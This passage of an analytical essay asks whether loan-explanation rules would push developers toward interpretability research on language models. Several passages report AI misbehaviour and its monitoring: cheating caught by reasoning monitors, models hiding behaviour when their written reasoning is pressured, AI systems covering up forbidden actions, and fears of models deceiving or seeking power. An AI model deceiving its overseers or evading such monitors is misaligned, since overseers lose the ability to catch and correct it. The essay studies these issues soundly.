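The written reasoning still has some use. In 2025 OpenAI research described by Naru News, a monitoring system with access only to a model's actions caught 60% of the cases of one kind of cheating, while a system that also had access to the model's reasoning caught 95%. A lender can use the reasoning to identify factors that may have affected a decision, but it needs other evidence that a factor did so before including it in a notice.

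### Testing from outside

Arcuschin and colleagues found the hidden effect of religion by changing the application and checking whether the decision changed, without looking inside any model. A lender can check a boosted-tree model the same way. If such tests are good enough for notices, the lender has much less need for interpretability research.

These tests are harder to run on a language model, but still possible. The same application can get different answers on different runs, so the lender has to repeat each test. Testing 20 factors ten times each would take 200 extra runs per refusal. At a hypothetical 10 cents a run, that would cost $20, which a lender could absorb more easily on a car loan than on a small credit line.

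Free text is a bigger problem than the price. If the lender deletes the sentence about an employment gap from a letter, the rest may stop making sense, and the decision may change for that reason. Outside tests also cover only the factors that someone or something has proposed, so a lender that never suspected religion was affecting decisions would not test for it.

Interpretability could help with that problem by showing which concepts were active inside the model when it refused the applicant. The lender could then change the related parts of the application and see whether the decision changed. The two methods complement each other, so a lender would have some reason to pay for both. But a lender that only wants to satisfy an examiner may find outside tests sufficient.

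### What the research can now show

In a discussion on Lawfare, one speaker distinguished explanations, which must make sense to people, from interpretability, which aims to be mechanically correct. If an athlete misses a shot, a mechanically correct account would cover where she stepped, how low she swung and how little fuel her muscles had left. A refusal notice must be that accurate and still fit into a few short phrases.

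A large language model has millions of neurons, each of which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's running calculation when active. Early researchers hoped to interpret models one neuron at a time, but most neurons in language models seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

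Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixture into cleaner "features". Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers had also begun to trace how features work together. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". At the time of Amodei's report, researchers had found only a small number of such paths, by hand.

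Work in 2026 has made individual neurons look more promising for interpretability. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can describe a model's computations about as compactly with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. Cammarata argued in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the field had misread the evidence for superposition and that people can now understand most neurons. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools.

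In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, explain why neurons had seemed to respond to unrelated things. They looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama, an open model, responds to questions about password-cracking software and about the Gospels. In both cases it pushes the model toward the word "John", which is part of the name of the program John the Ripper and the name of the author of the fourth Gospel.

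Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off to see which ones a model needs to recall a fact. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got the fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. So a model's knowledge may be readable even when it is spread across many neurons.

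For a lender, the difficulty is the number of neurons involved. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how many neurons a model needs at each step. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models. For each word or part of a word, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. Google's largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A model processes thousands of words in a loan application, so even if every neuron is readable, someone has to combine a huge number of small contributions into "irregular income" or "recent missed payment".

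Interpretability tools can also lead people to see reasons that are not there. Neuroscientists once scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people, and found apparent brain activity because their statistics were faulty. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives. A regulator could use the same test, and a lender should not rely on a tool that finds equally convincing reasons for refusing a loan in a random network.

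Interpretability can show which factors a language model used, but someone must still decide which of them count as principal. In the earlier example with three factors, sound methods ranked the reasons differently even though every term of the lender's formula was visible.

Interpretability research may help with discrimination sooner than with individual notices. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 language models on hiring decisions for 177 occupations. The models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones, and the researchers traced these patterns to the models' training and internal representations. A supervisor could use such findings to question an entire system, but not to establish whether a particular candidate was rejected because of her disability.

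The tools also work unevenly in practice. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model by extra training. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples. A lender with labelled data and a narrow question may likewise do better with older methods.

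### Ways for lenders and developers to avoid the problem

A lender that uses a language model to make the decision itself can still avoid asking the model's developer for anything by having an employee approve each result. A genuine review can release the lender from some duties to explain in the EU and the UK, but not from its duties under ECOA in the United States.

A lender can also send applicants whatever reasons the model writes and hope that nobody checks them. This is probably the greatest threat to the demand for better explanations. Applicants cannot tell when a plausible reason is false, the CFPB has cut back its enforcement, and the US model-risk guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI. A lender that doesn't expect to be checked has little reason to pay for accurate explanations when the model's own look the same and are free.

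Developers can use their contracts to leave the problem with their customers. In late 2025, OpenAI's usage policies barred customers from automating high-stakes credit decisions without human review. Google's policy required human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights in fields such as finance, and Anthropic's required a qualified person to review consumer-facing uses such as loan approvals.

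These terms allow lenders to use the models for credit decisions but require a person to review the recommendations. That protects the developer from the worst publicity and may prevent some bad refusals. But it doesn't show the reviewer why the model recommended a refusal, so the developer can sell to lenders without solving the problem Amodei described.

### What the AI Act asks of model developers

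The EU's AI Act places some duties directly on the makers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required them to keep technical documentation. They must also give companies that build the models into their own systems enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do, and to comply with their own duties under the Act. Article 55 further requires makers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

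A bank that builds a credit-scoring system on a language model could try to use Article 53 to make the model's developer provide tools for explaining individual results. Once the high-risk rules apply, the bank will have to make its system transparent enough for its staff to interpret the output, and it could argue that it cannot do this without those tools.

The text gives the argument some support, but the Act's list of what developers must supply covers matters such as the model's intended tasks, architecture, permitted uses and training data, and nothing on it would explain a single output. The duty also refers to obligations under the AI Act, so a bank could not rely on it to meet the GDPR's right to an explanation. Article 55 can be read in a similar way, with developers examining the inside of their models as part of an evaluation, but they can probably also comply by testing the models'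 behaviour.

### Why developers study their models anyway

Frontier developers were funding interpretability before any lender asked them to, and they mostly cite safety as the reason. Amodei's essay is mainly about the fear that a powerful model could deceive people or seek power without its makers noticing. He wants something like a brain scan that would reveal such tendencies. In April 2025 he expected that a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models would exist within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most model problems by 2027. He mentions lending only in one example and, less directly, in one remark about commercial plans.

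Lindsey's update of December 2026 has the same emphasis. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, but now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that AI systems have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team describes moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well.

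Companies' stated motives deserve some skepticism, and a developer with safety aims may also welcome paying customers. But these updates are mainly for other researchers, and a company would have little reason to hide an interest in credit decisions. The rules will most likely add some money and practical test cases to work that would go ahead without them.

Part of that work would help both lenders and safety teams. A lender wants to know whether religion affected a refusal when the model's written reasoning mentions only debt, and a safety team wants to know whether a model is pursuing an aim that its written reasoning doesn't mention. Loan decisions would be a useful trial for methods of finding unmentioned influences before they are used on harder cases, because researchers can alter the application and check the result.

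Other work would have little value for safety. Lenders need a short list of ordinary factors for one narrow task, and they know in advance most of what could matter. A safety team may be looking for something nobody has thought of, in a model that can do a very wide range of tasks. A constrained network like Equifax's suits a lender, but a frontier developer would learn almost nothing from it about its own models.

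The rules could even make safety worse. If lenders will pay for explanations that read well and satisfy lawyers, a developer has a reason to train its models to produce them. Google's accidental run suggests that pressure on what a model writes can hide its behaviour without changing it. The developer would then lose one of its main current ways of catching misconduct by its models.

### Which rule changes would help

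Each part of the chain has a different weakness, so no single reform would be enough.

| What has to happen | Main weakness now | Change that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders have to give accurate reasons | Hardly anyone checks | Regulators rerun models on random samples of refusals and publish the error rates |
| Lenders ask developers for explanations | Lenders can send the model's own account untested | Regulators state that such an account is acceptable only if the lender has tested it, and extend model-risk guidance to generative AI |
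| The business is worth the cost of research | Lenders do not know what would satisfy a regulator, and credit is a small market | Regulators in credit, hiring and insurance adopt a similar test, and give firms that pass it some legal certainty |
| The research makes models safer | Developers can profit from explanations that merely sound good | Developers disclose whether they trained a model on the content of its explanations, and how they tested its accuracy |

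Checks on real loan refusals matter most, because the other changes achieve little if lenders face no consequences for giving false reasons. These checks would also help borrowers whose lenders have never used a language model.

Amodei opposed making companies scan their models, at least at that stage, because it was not clear what a law should require. He preferred requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. His objection is reasonable for a law that prescribes a method, but weaker for one that sets a result, such as a maximum share of a lender's notices naming a factor that did not affect the decision. The lender could meet that limit using a scorecard, outside tests or interpretability, and the regulator would not have to judge which branch of research was most promising.

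However, a rule of that kind would let lenders choose the cheapest method, which for most of them would be a simple model. A stricter check on accuracy would strengthen the case for leaving the decision to a scorecard and using the language model only to read documents. Refused applicants would benefit because they would get reasons that someone can verify, but frontier developers would gain no new motive to study their models.

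The rules would do most to push frontier developers toward interpretability if lenders found that language models could safely approve many applicants whom simpler models turn away. Lenders that kept using scorecards would then lose good business, and a developer that could supply accurate reasons for its model's decisions would have something valuable to sell. A regulator could check whether such applicants exist by asking lenders to compare the models on the same applications.
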